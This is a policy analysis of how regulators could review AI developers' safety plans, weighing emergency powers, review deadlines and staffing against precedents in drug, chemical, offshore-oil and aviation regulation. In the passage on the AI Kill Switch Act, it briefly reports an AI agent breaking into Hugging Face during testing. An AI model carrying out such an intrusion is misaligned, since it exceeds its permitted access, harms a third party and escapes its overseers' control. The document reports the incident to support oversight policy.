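Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would leave the first decision to a federal judge, which would make the emergency power harder for a hostile official to abuse. It would also fit better with *Freedman v. Maryland*, if a court decided that the case applied to AI models. Going to a judge could cause delay, although federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours when they have to. A greater difficulty may be that a judge has no technical staff and would have to choose quickly between the government's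 experts and the developer's. The FRONTIER Act avoids that difficulty at first by letting the department act on its own evidence, but this leaves the developer without review by a judge for up to 45 days.

Neither approach had become law by early December 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act with six sponsors and still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that clear committee can also stall. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by then. The Senate negotiations over a role for the courts do not appear to have produced a law either. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless it passes before then.

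Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

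The largest change is that the bill, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws this ban was aimed at. The ban would also cover any requirement for approval before release, so no state could set up an approval regime for catastrophic risks.

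An outline that Trahan released on 19 November would instead leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That might allow a state to require approval, depending on the final text, which she has not released. It would also reduce the savings companies hope to get from a single federal standard. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, told a panel in December that the industry wants one standard for all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

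Critics also noticed that the bill does not protect whistleblowers, which matters because a scheme without advance review depends more than most on employees speaking up. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. That slightly overstates the problem, because members of the public, including employees, could report serious incidents confidentially to the under secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, is more accurate in saying that employees could report what they see but that nothing in the bill would protect their jobs afterwards.

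### The EU's AI Act

The European Union does not require approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model either, but its AI Act lets officials intervene even when there is no imminent danger.

The strictest duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. Their developers must assess and reduce severe risks. Most of the large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to do this. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. Meta declined to sign, so it has to find another way to show that it complies. Kodama and Chen note that companies in its position may get more requests for information.

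Before releasing a new model, signatories to the Code also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model. This resembles the timed government review described earlier, except that the testers come from outside the government and the developer doesn't have to wait for an official's answer. If something goes wrong, signatories have 2 to 15 days to report it, depending on the harm.

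The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If a developer is breaking the Act, the Commission can require it to comply. If testing raises serious and substantiated concern about a severe risk, the Commission can require new safeguards, and it can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it where necessary. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

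The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers commitments, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. The Act also gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's product rules, which normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond before officials impose a measure. Officials can act sooner in an emergency. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an investigation, and a restriction on a model does not automatically expire after 45 or 90 days.

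| Law or bill | Who judges whether a plan is good enough | When the government can restrict a model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nobody, if the plan covers the required topics | The law gives no such power |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier, for the largest developers | When the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, usually once the plan is in use | When the developer breaks the Act or testing raises serious concern about a severe risk |

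These powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell how willing the Commission is to use them against a model that millions of Europeans rely on.

### Danger that is not yet imminent

The main objection to relying on emergency orders is that they may come too late, especially for a model whose weights the developer has published. Under the FRONTIER Act, Corvane can publish its report on a new model at the moment of release, which gives officials no time to prepare. The verifier might report only every six months, and a developer below the top tier doesn't need a verifier.

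Emergency powers can easily be drafted too narrowly, as a rival bill shows. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

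Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can reply that its emergency power covers training and use inside the company, so the secretary could act before a release if somebody warned of a danger. The verifier has access to the company's unredacted records, systems and staff, and must also examine the risks from internal use. A good verifier might learn of a dangerous model months before the public does, and before a reviewer who first sees the model when Corvane applies to release it.

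The bill's definition of imminence may also be wider than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, the secretary would have to show that the risk exists now, not that the disaster is close. The secretary could then block many powerful models, which would bring the scheme much closer to a government veto. A court might well decide that Congress meant something narrower when it called the orders "emergency" orders, but developers and officials would not know which reading was right until somebody sued.

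On the narrower reading, there is a gap for models that pose no immediate threat but whose safeguards a verifier has found inadequate. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a "starting point" for closing the widening gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

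Congress could fill the gap with a milder power that takes effect earlier. If a verifier judged Corvane's response inadequate, the under secretary might have 30 days to order a specific fix or limit the model to existing customers until Corvane made the fix. Corvane could keep selling the model if the under secretary did nothing, so a slow office would not hold up the industry. Officials would again have to judge whether a safety measure was adequate, which opponents of approval doubt they can do. But they would do so only after a verifier had found fault, and they would have the verifier's evidence.

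## What deadlines do to the quality of review

A review deadline stops officials from holding up a safety plan indefinitely, but it may push them to approve a plan that nobody has properly examined. Which effect is stronger depends on what happens to a plan if the authority misses the deadline, how many qualified staff the authority has, and how easily it can reject a plan. US regulators of medicines, chemicals, offshore wells and chemical plants have worked under very different combinations of these conditions.

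### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has promised to decide on most applications by a target date. In 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law requires the FDA to meet these dates. If it is late, the drug stays off the market, and it can meet a target by either approving or refusing a drug. But the agency has a strong reason to be on time, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and in 2008 they paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA planned to spend on reviewing new drugs.

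The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. That still exceeded the target, partly because the FDA sends some applications back for another round of review. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so these averages can't isolate the effect of the deadlines.

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, investigated whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2005. After 1992, the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks before each deadline. Carpenter and his colleagues compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

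| What happened to the drug later | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The company withdrew it for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| It received a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The company stopped selling at least one form of it | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The odds of a problem are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were five and a half times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline. The confidence intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems. The last row is weaker evidence about safety, since a company may drop a form of a drug because it sells badly.

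The FDA said it could not reproduce these results. Carpenter checked the data and admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings, though he said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

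Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. These counts give an odds ratio of about 3.4, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 8, compared with about 5 from the original percentages. The link remains after the correction, but it is based on only two dozen drugs, and reclassifying a few of them would change the estimate noticeably.

The two sides also disagreed about which drugs the FDA had approved near a deadline. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's corrected data, the share was only 28%.

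Even with perfect data, the comparison would not prove that deadlines caused the problems. Reviewers probably take longer over drugs with worrying side effects, so more of the risky drugs would reach the deadline undecided. If that were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have at least as many problems as those approved just before it. A comparison with all other drugs can't test this, because that group includes both early and late approvals.

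Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* contrasted this with Carpenter's view that the deadlines put pressure on the agency to approve drugs. The drugs approved just before a deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

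In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other political scientists again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Their data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this might be because deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. They also found clear errors in the data. Nardinelli had an interest in the answer because he was an FDA economist, and Carpenter had an interest in it too.

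Later work by other researchers gives the theory some support. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Medicines approved near a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other medicines. But medicines reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. A short review can therefore still be careful. Reviewers presumably finish quickly when the evidence is clear.

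*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that patients later reported more serious side effects from those drugs. Difficult drugs take longer to review, but their reviews aren't obviously more likely to end in December, so this pattern looks more like hurried work, although companies may also time their applications.

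Deadlines probably lower the quality of some reviews, even when silence doesn't count as approval and reviewers are free to refuse, though the size of the effect is uncertain. They also got useful drugs to patients months earlier, and most drugs approved near a deadline were neither withdrawn nor given a black-box warning. However, nobody can recall published model weights the way a drug company can stop selling a medicine when problems emerge.

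### New chemicals before and after 2016

Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if EPA did not act before the review period ended, whereas a new drug needed explicit approval. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it started making the chemical, and EPA could extend the period to 180 days.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this arrangement in *Chemical Regulation* (2005). Companies had submitted notices for about 32,000 new chemicals since 1979, and EPA had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of those chemicals. EPA estimated that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data.

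EPA therefore intervened in about one case in nine. The totals don't separate the chemicals that reviewers judged safe from those they lacked the time or data to judge. In both cases EPA did nothing and the company went ahead.

In 2016 Congress required EPA to make a formal finding about the risk of each new chemical before anyone could manufacture it. GAO reported in February 2023 that EPA typically finished within the 90-day period less than 10% of the time in the reviews it had completed since 2017. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, complained that reviews took up to a year or longer, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*.

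EPA mainly blamed a staff shortage. GAO's next report, in January 2025, put more weight on management. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, described the report as siding with manufacturers because it faulted EPA for having no standard review process. Both explanations can be true, since a small staff loses more time if each reviewer works differently.

A late review hurts the manufacturer far more than it hurts EPA. If EPA misses the deadline, the amended law makes it refund the company's fee unless the company caused the delay, but the company still cannot sell the chemical. The two can also agree to suspend the review period, and a company has good reason to agree if it expects a refusal otherwise. Missed deadlines can harm the public too. GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* points out that delays could give existing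 chemicals an advantage over new ones that may be safer. Slow approval of an AI developer's safety plan could similarly keep customers on an older model with weaker safeguards.

Reviewers still faced pressure after silence stopped counting as permission. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* recounts complaints from people inside EPA that the agency was putting the 90-day deadline ahead of possible safety risks. The complaints prompted an investigation by EPA's inspector general, whose August 2023 report described inconsistencies in the process and too few resources for it to work as intended. The complaints don't prove that EPA rushed its reviews, and they seem odd given that it missed nine deadlines in ten. One possible explanation is that managers with a backlog press their staff harder.

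The backlog continued into 2025. According to National Law Review, GAO's update of its list of high-risk government programmes found that EPA still had difficulty deciding on new chemicals within 90 days. In May 2025 EPA announced that it would move more than 130 scientific and technical staff to its chemicals office, which had more than 500 overdue reviews of new chemicals.

When EPA couldn't keep up with its reviews before 2016, the public bore the risk of chemicals it had not fully examined, whereas afterwards manufacturers bore the delay. An agency that must give a reasoned answer may miss the deadline in almost every case, so a legislature can't assume that officials will work faster because silence no longer lets a product through. The comparison is still not a true experiment on the effect of treating silence as approval.

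The comparison can't show how much the default itself slowed EPA, because Congress changed the reviewers' task at the same time. They now had to consider a chemical's foreseeable uses as well as those its maker intended, and to impose restrictions or demand tests where they lacked information. There is also no fair figure for lateness before 2016, because a review that ran out of time didn't count as late. Most importantly, nobody has measured how much harm came from chemicals that passed because EPA was silent. Without that measurement, the number of missed deadlines is weak evidence of whether the slower reviews protect people better.

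### BP's two plans for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil then flowed from BP's Macondo well for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling, had approved two plans that BP was required to submit. The exploration plan described the wells BP wanted to drill and the risks at that site, and the spill-response plan covered what BP would do if oil escaped anywhere in the Gulf.

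The law gave the Minerals Management Service (MMS) at most 30 days to review an exploration plan and its environmental effects. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010), a White House review of the agency's procedures, describes how MMS handled the Macondo well. MMS used a categorical exclusion, a rule that exempts a type of activity from a new environmental assessment because it doesn't normally do significant damage. The reviewers relied on studies the agency had made of much larger areas of the Gulf before it sold the lease, and did not analyse what a spill at the Macondo site might do.

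According to those studies, oil from a deepwater spill would break down before it reached the shore and have a "minimal" effect. In an earlier assessment, from 2000, MMS had warned that a deepwater blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas, could take 60 to 120 days to stop, and had recommended more research. But MMS decided that none of the research was important enough to delay drilling.

BP's exploration plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels spilled a day and claimed that the company could respond to a spill of 300,000. MMS compared the two numbers and approved the plan without establishing whether BP could do what it claimed. The actual spill averaged about 56,000 barrels a day, based on the total of 4.9 million barrels in GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012). That was well below the worst case, but it still overwhelmed the response.

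MMS approved the drilling permits even faster than the exploration plan.

| What BP submitted | Received | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration plan | 23 February 2009 | 6 April 2009 | 42 |
| Drilling permit | 13 May 2009 | 22 May 2009 | 9 |
| Revised permit, with a different rig | 25 January 2010 | 29 January 2010 | 4 |
| Permit to drill around part of the well | 15 March 2010 | 15 March 2010 | 0 |
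| Revision of that permit | 15 April 2010 | 15 April 2010 | 0 |

The exploration plan could take 42 days because the 30-day period began only when MMS accepted the plan as complete. The 30-day limit did not apply to the drilling permits, yet MMS approved the last of them on the day it arrived, five days before the explosion. A longer limit for exploration plans would not have affected that approval.

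The flaws in the spill-response plan are even harder to blame on a short deadline, because federal law lets an operator work for up to two years while officials review its plan, if the operator certifies that it can respond to a spill. BP's plan, dated June 2009, discussed protecting walruses and seals, which do not live in the Gulf. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, by PEER, a group that represents public employees on environmental issues, also found that the plan referred to equipment lists that did not exist and had no information about how to deal with a deepwater blowout. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill* says BP copied the text about walruses from a plan for the Arctic.

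Both groups wanted stricter regulation, but their basic complaint was easy to check. Members of Congress found that the Gulf plans of three other oil companies also mentioned walruses. MMS had therefore missed the same obvious mistake in several plans, probably because its staff checked whether each plan had the required chapters without reading them closely. An AI authority that spent its time on completeness checks could similarly miss obvious mistakes in a safety plan that a developer had copied from another company.

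The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Obama, recommended that Congress extend the 30-day limit to 60 days. It also recommended that the agency not treat a plan as "submitted" until all the required content and environmental reviews were complete and good enough to support a decision. The second change could matter more than the extra 30 days because the clock wouldn't start until the analysis was good enough. However, it would also let the agency postpone the deadline for as long as it considered the analysis poor.

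Only the drilling regulator had to approve spill-response plans, and it rarely showed them to other agencies or the public. The National Commission recommended adding reviewers with different knowledge: the Coast Guard, EPA and the government's ocean agency would also review and approve the plans, and the public could comment. A biologist from the ocean agency, for example, could have spotted within minutes that walruses didn't belong in a plan for the Gulf of Mexico.

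The Council on Environmental Quality went further and recommended eliminating the 30-day limit. Congress adopted neither proposal. The Interior Department nevertheless tightened its requirements for plans and permits, and GAO found that reviewing some of them initially took more time and staff. An agency can evidently make its reviews more demanding even when the deadline stays the same, if it is willing to and can require more from the applicant before the review period begins.

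### A queue of chemical plants

The United States has also tried reviewing safety plans without a deadline. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required security plans from plants that held dangerous chemicals and that it considered at high risk of a terrorist attack. Officials had to approve each plan, but the plants kept operating while they waited for approval.

The department soon had thousands of plans to review. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to finish reviewing the roughly 3,120 plans in its queue, at a rate of about 30 to 40 a month. The estimate did not include the time needed to inspect the plants afterwards and check whether they had followed their plans.

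The lack of a deadline left most plants without any decision for years and did not lead to a thorough review of every plan.

The forecast was too pessimistic. The department simplified its procedures, and by 2015 about 900 plants were still waiting, a backlog that GAO expected to take another nine to twelve months to clear. Congress had also created a faster route in December 2014. A plant in one of the two lower-risk groups could choose from security measures that the department had specified in detail and certify that its plan met the guidance. Officials then had 100 days to review the plan and could reject it only if it was deficient on its face. They did not have to inspect the plant before approving the plan.

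By April 2017, only two of the 2,496 eligible plants had chosen the faster route. Many had already submitted an ordinary plan when it opened, and the ordinary route had become quicker. The prescribed measures also gave plants less freedom, and some valued inspectors' advice on the ordinary route. The two plants that chose the faster route were small and had little security expertise of their own, so a list of measures suited them.

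An AI authority could copy this idea by offering a quick decision to any developer that accepted a standard set of restrictions, such as the default rule described earlier. Frontier developers have plenty of technical staff and would want more freedom, so they might ignore the offer, as most chemical plants did. Quick decisions would also require reviewers to have a specific list to check a plan against, rather than a general duty to make a model safe.

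GAO reported in 2015 that inspectors had found 34 of the 69 chemical plants they visited not fully compliant with their approved plans. An authority that spends all its staff time on meeting a review deadline may have nobody left to check for compliance. Congress let the chemical plant programme lapse in July 2023.

### Review periods and the pace of AI releases

AI models change much faster than chemical plants and oil wells. Epoch AI, a research organisation that ranks models on a combined index of capability, calculated in 2026 that a model's lead over its rivals lasted a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day review would last about three-fifths as long as that lead, a 90-day review nearly twice as long, and a 365-day review more than seven times as long.

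The effect on Corvane depends on whether its rivals also have to wait. If only Corvane waits 90 days, its model may no longer be the best available when it reaches customers. If every developer waits 90 days, each model comes out three months later but the order stays the same. The main commercial danger is therefore uneven delay. An authority that spent 60 days on one company's model and 120 on another's would create a gap longer than the usual lead, even if it met its legal deadline both times.

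Despite the seven-week figure, a 90-day review can still be useful when it ends. A model that has fallen to second place can still help someone attack a power grid, and reviewers who understand it will probably learn something about its successor. But a slow authority will often be assessing one generation of models while the developer finishes training the next.

The workload matters at least as much as the length of the deadline. In the earlier example, five developers each submit four models a year, so the authority has 20 reviews to do. Suppose a proper review takes 300 working days of staff time, which is only a guess and is ten times the figure Braithwaite gave for an innovative mine plan. The reviews then take 6,000 working days a year. If each employee works 220 days a year, the authority needs 28 people, which is most of the staff that CAISI's whole budget would pay for.

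Developers often release models at about the same time to compete, so the authority also has to plan for all five submitting on the same day. The table assumes that reviewers can divide the work evenly.

| Review period | Seven-week leads that it spans | Average number of open reviews, if each takes the full period | Staff needed to finish five reviews that start together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.6 | 1.6 | 83 |
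| 90 days | 1.8 | 4.9 | 28 |
| 365 days | 7.4 | 20 | 7 |

Under a 90-day deadline, the 28 people who can handle the average workload can also just about handle five submissions at once. Under a 30-day deadline, the authority would need three times as many people, and most of them would have little to do between waves of submissions. Without them, it would have to review less, refuse more models or miss deadlines. This is probably the strongest practical argument against a 30-day approval regime, unless the law requires reviewers to examine only a small part of the risk.

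Extending the deadline from 90 days to a year would not reduce the number of staff the authority needs, because it would still have 20 models a year to review. The seven people in the last row could finish one group of five models, but three more groups would arrive before they were done. An authority with 20 people would complete fewer than 15 reviews a year and fall about five further behind every year, whatever the deadline. A longer deadline helps only with temporary peaks in workload and with tests that can't go faster, such as watching how a model behaves over several weeks. It doesn't make up for a permanent shortage of staff, which is also part of EPA's trouble with state air-pollution plans.

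The rule on which changes need a new review can matter more than the deadline. If every monthly update counted as a new model, the five developers would submit 60 models a year and the authority would need 82 people. If the authority reviewed company-wide plans instead, and each developer revised its plan twice a year, it would need only 14 people for the ten reviews. New models would not have to wait for review, so the seven-week lead would matter much less, but the authority would have to trust each developer to apply its plan.

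One compromise is to give full reviews only to substantially new models. If five of the 20 models needed 300 days of work each and the other 15 needed 30, the total would fall from 6,000 days to 1,950, which nine people could do. But developers would then have a reason to describe a major advance as a small update, and the authority would have to keep revising what it counts as routine. The categorical exclusion that MMS used for the Macondo well dated from 1986, and by 2009 the number of wells producing oil in more than 1,000 feet of Gulf water had grown from 65 to 602.

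## Whether a regulator can tell an adequate safety plan from an inadequate one

Approving plans protects the public only if the authority approves adequate plans more often than inadequate ones. An authority that approved 80% of the adequate plans and 80% of the inadequate ones would do no better than one that approved 80% of all plans at random. To do better, it needs an agreed standard for what is safe enough, evidence it can check, and staff who know how to check it. Offshore oil regulators in Britain and Australia have worked on all three for about three decades, and their record is the best available guide to what an AI authority could achieve.

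### Britain after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and the disaster killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990 that government inspections of the platform had been too superficial to test whether it was safe.

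Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards. He also wanted the Health and Safety Executive to take over from the Department of Energy, which had the conflicting jobs of promoting oil production and policing it. Britain adopted both recommendations. Under regulations passed in 1992, no installation may operate unless the regulator has accepted its safety case, though existing platforms had until late 1995 to get theirs accepted.

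British law already had a standard for judging these documents. Operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, a court explained that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive also normally treats a chance of death of about 1 in 1,000 per year as the most that any worker should face. These rules give engineers a shared test, even when they disagree about whether a second fire pump is worth the money.

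### How Australia's regulator reviews a safety case

Australia followed Britain's example. Its offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), reviews safety cases to protect workers and separate environment plans to protect the sea. The standard is similar to Britain's. Environment plans must reduce risks both to as low as reasonably practicable and to "an acceptable level", according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Replacement Explanatory Statement* (2023).

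NOPSEMA has 90 days to assess a new safety case and 30 days to assess a revised one, according to its *Safety case lifecycle management*. If it can't decide in time, it may extend the period, but it must give the operator its reasons and, where possible, a timetable.

NOPSEMA's reviewers examine only parts of a safety case in detail. Its *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) tells them to generally assume that the operator's information is correct. They always look closely at how the operator identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, which control measures are critical, and whether the workforce helped to write the document. For a new safety case, they also examine at least three topics in detail, including, where possible, two specific accidents, such as a blowout. They choose these topics based on risk, new technology and the findings of earlier inspections. Inspectors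 visit facilities separately from this assessment.

The policy also normally limits reviewers to two requests for information on a new safety case and one on a revision. If they still can't decide, NOPSEMA treats that as a sign of a poor safety case and prefers to refuse it. It also prefers refusing a safety case to accepting it with conditions. An AI authority that adopted these rules could not keep Corvane waiting by asking endless questions, and Corvane would have a good reason to write its plan clearly.

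An operator facing rejection can change its safety case and resubmit it, usually within 180 days. If the regulator rejects a revision, the old safety case normally stays in force.

| Type of plan | Period | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| New safety cases | 2025 | 12 | 2 |
| Revised safety cases | 2025 | 81 | 18 |
| Environment plans | July 2025 to June 2026 | 28 | 1 |

The safety-case counts are calculated from the percentages in NOPSEMA's *Quarterly Tables 2025*, and the environment figures come from NOPSEMA's *EPBC Streamlining Performance Report*. Two environment plans were also stopped or cancelled, by either the operators or NOPSEMA, and another 19 from that year were still under review.

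NOPSEMA refused about 18% of the safety cases, so its approval is not a formality. But the tables do not separate plans it accepted at once from those it accepted after changes, or count its requests for information. Such requests seem to be common. When NOPSEMA paused its review of Equinor's plan to drill in the Great Australian Bight in 2019 and gave the company 60 days to fill gaps, it told The New Daily (2019) that this was "a normal step in the assessment process". It accepted the plan that December, and Equinor gave up the project two months later.

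The refusal rate also doesn't show that NOPSEMA refused the right safety cases. Checking this would require comparing accidents under good and bad safety cases, but operators can't put the refused ones into practice.

### Decisions that arrive "on time"

NOPSEMA met its deadline for every safety case in 2025, but this figure can't be compared directly with EPA's much worse record on new chemicals. NOPSEMA meets a deadline if it sends its first formal notice on time, even if it only uses the notice to explain why it can't decide yet and to give a timetable. Applicants could therefore wait a very long time for a decision even when NOPSEMA meets every deadline.

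Environment plans have had such waits. According to an industry body's account of evidence to the Australian Senate, plans in 2023 had been under review for an average of 562 days for exploration and 400 days for development, compared with about 180 days before (Oilfield Technology's *Offshore approval wait times reach 562 days*). Jadestone waited 834 days for approval of its plan for the Stag oilfield (Energy News Bulletin's *NOPSEMA clears its decks of its longest running environmental plan application*).

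The delays followed a 2022 court ruling that NOPSEMA should not have accepted a drilling plan from the oil company Santos, because Santos had not consulted the Tiwi Islanders properly. After the ruling, neither operators nor officials were sure whom a company had to consult. This uncertainty about one part of the standard roughly tripled the wait for exploration plans, even though NOPSEMA had experienced reviewers and a settled process. A regulator reviewing frontier AI safety plans would face similar uncertainty about nearly every part of the standard.

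### Who does the checking

NOPSEMA has far more staff than CAISI. Its *2024–25 Cost Effectiveness Report* gives an average of about 171 employees in a year when 168 facilities were subject to safety-case levies. Many of those employees work on wells, the environment or administration, so fewer can judge a safety case. The agency spent A$53 million that year (roughly US$34 million), more than three times CAISI's budget. It also regulates an industry whose main hazards engineers have studied for decades.

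Operators pay for most of this, which protects the regulator from budget cuts but gives it a financial reason to accept safety cases. Operators owe the safety-case levy only once NOPSEMA accepts a safety case, and for most facilities they then pay it every year. NOPSEMA's income also weakened when environment plans stalled, and the government gave it an extra A$20 million. An AI authority would do better to charge developers for submitting a plan, whether or not it approves the plan, so that it doesn't lose income by refusing one.

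A regulator without skilled reviewers can approve an inadequate plan, as happened in Australia. In August 2009 the Montara well, off the country's north-west coast, blew out and leaked oil for more than ten weeks. A department of the Northern Territory government, which was then responsible for approving drilling plans there, had approved the plan for Montara. The official inquiry found that it should not have done so, because the plan did not follow sensible oilfield practice. The standard was available and the fault was visible in the documents, but the officials weren't diligent enough to catch it. Parliament later gave NOPSEMA the oversight of wells.

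### What accident rates can and can't prove

Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. This is encouraging, but such disasters were also rare before 1988. If they had happened once every 20 years on average and nothing had improved, there would still be about an 18% chance of none in the 34 years since the 1992 regulations. The effect of safety cases is also hard to separate from that of other improvements. Britain required emergency valves on pipelines in 1989, before it required safety cases, and it changed the regulator at the same time as the rules.

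In Australia, NOPSEMA (2026) reported no deaths and injury rates near five-year lows for 2025. The yearly counts in NOPSEMA's *Annual Tables 2026* (2026) go back further, and they allow a rough comparison of 2017–2019 with 2023–2025 because the industry worked almost the same number of hours in both periods.

| | 2017–2019 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked offshore | 41.0 million | 41.7 million |
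| Recordable injuries | 172 | 237 |
| Injuries per million hours | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Uncontrolled gas or oil-vapour releases of 1 to 300 kg | 68 | 30 |

Injuries rose by more than a third while releases fell by more than half. Releases are probably the better guide to the risk of a major accident, since an injury such as a slip on a stair doesn't threaten the platform. But Australia required safety cases throughout both periods, so the requirement can't by itself explain either change. More of the hours worked in the later period were on drilling rigs and vessels, which have different hazards from fixed platforms, and some operators may have become more willing to report injuries.

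The same tables suggest that a good plan does not guarantee a safe platform. In 2025 operators reported more than 200 cases in which a control measure critical to safety was damaged, lost or otherwise failed. Accepted safety cases rely on these measures. Yet from 2017 to March 2026 NOPSEMA asked for a revised safety case only 11 times and gave notice that it might withdraw acceptance only three times.

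Buhl and colleagues note that the nature of the risk makes hard evidence for safety cases difficult to produce, so the lack of it doesn't show that safety cases fail. But supporters of plan approval for AI can't point to a measured reduction in disasters.

### The Nimrod and Leveson's objection

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and exploded. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

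In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that the job was finished. QinetiQ, which the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, supported the result without properly checking it. A reviewer could have found the problem in an afternoon by counting the open hazards.

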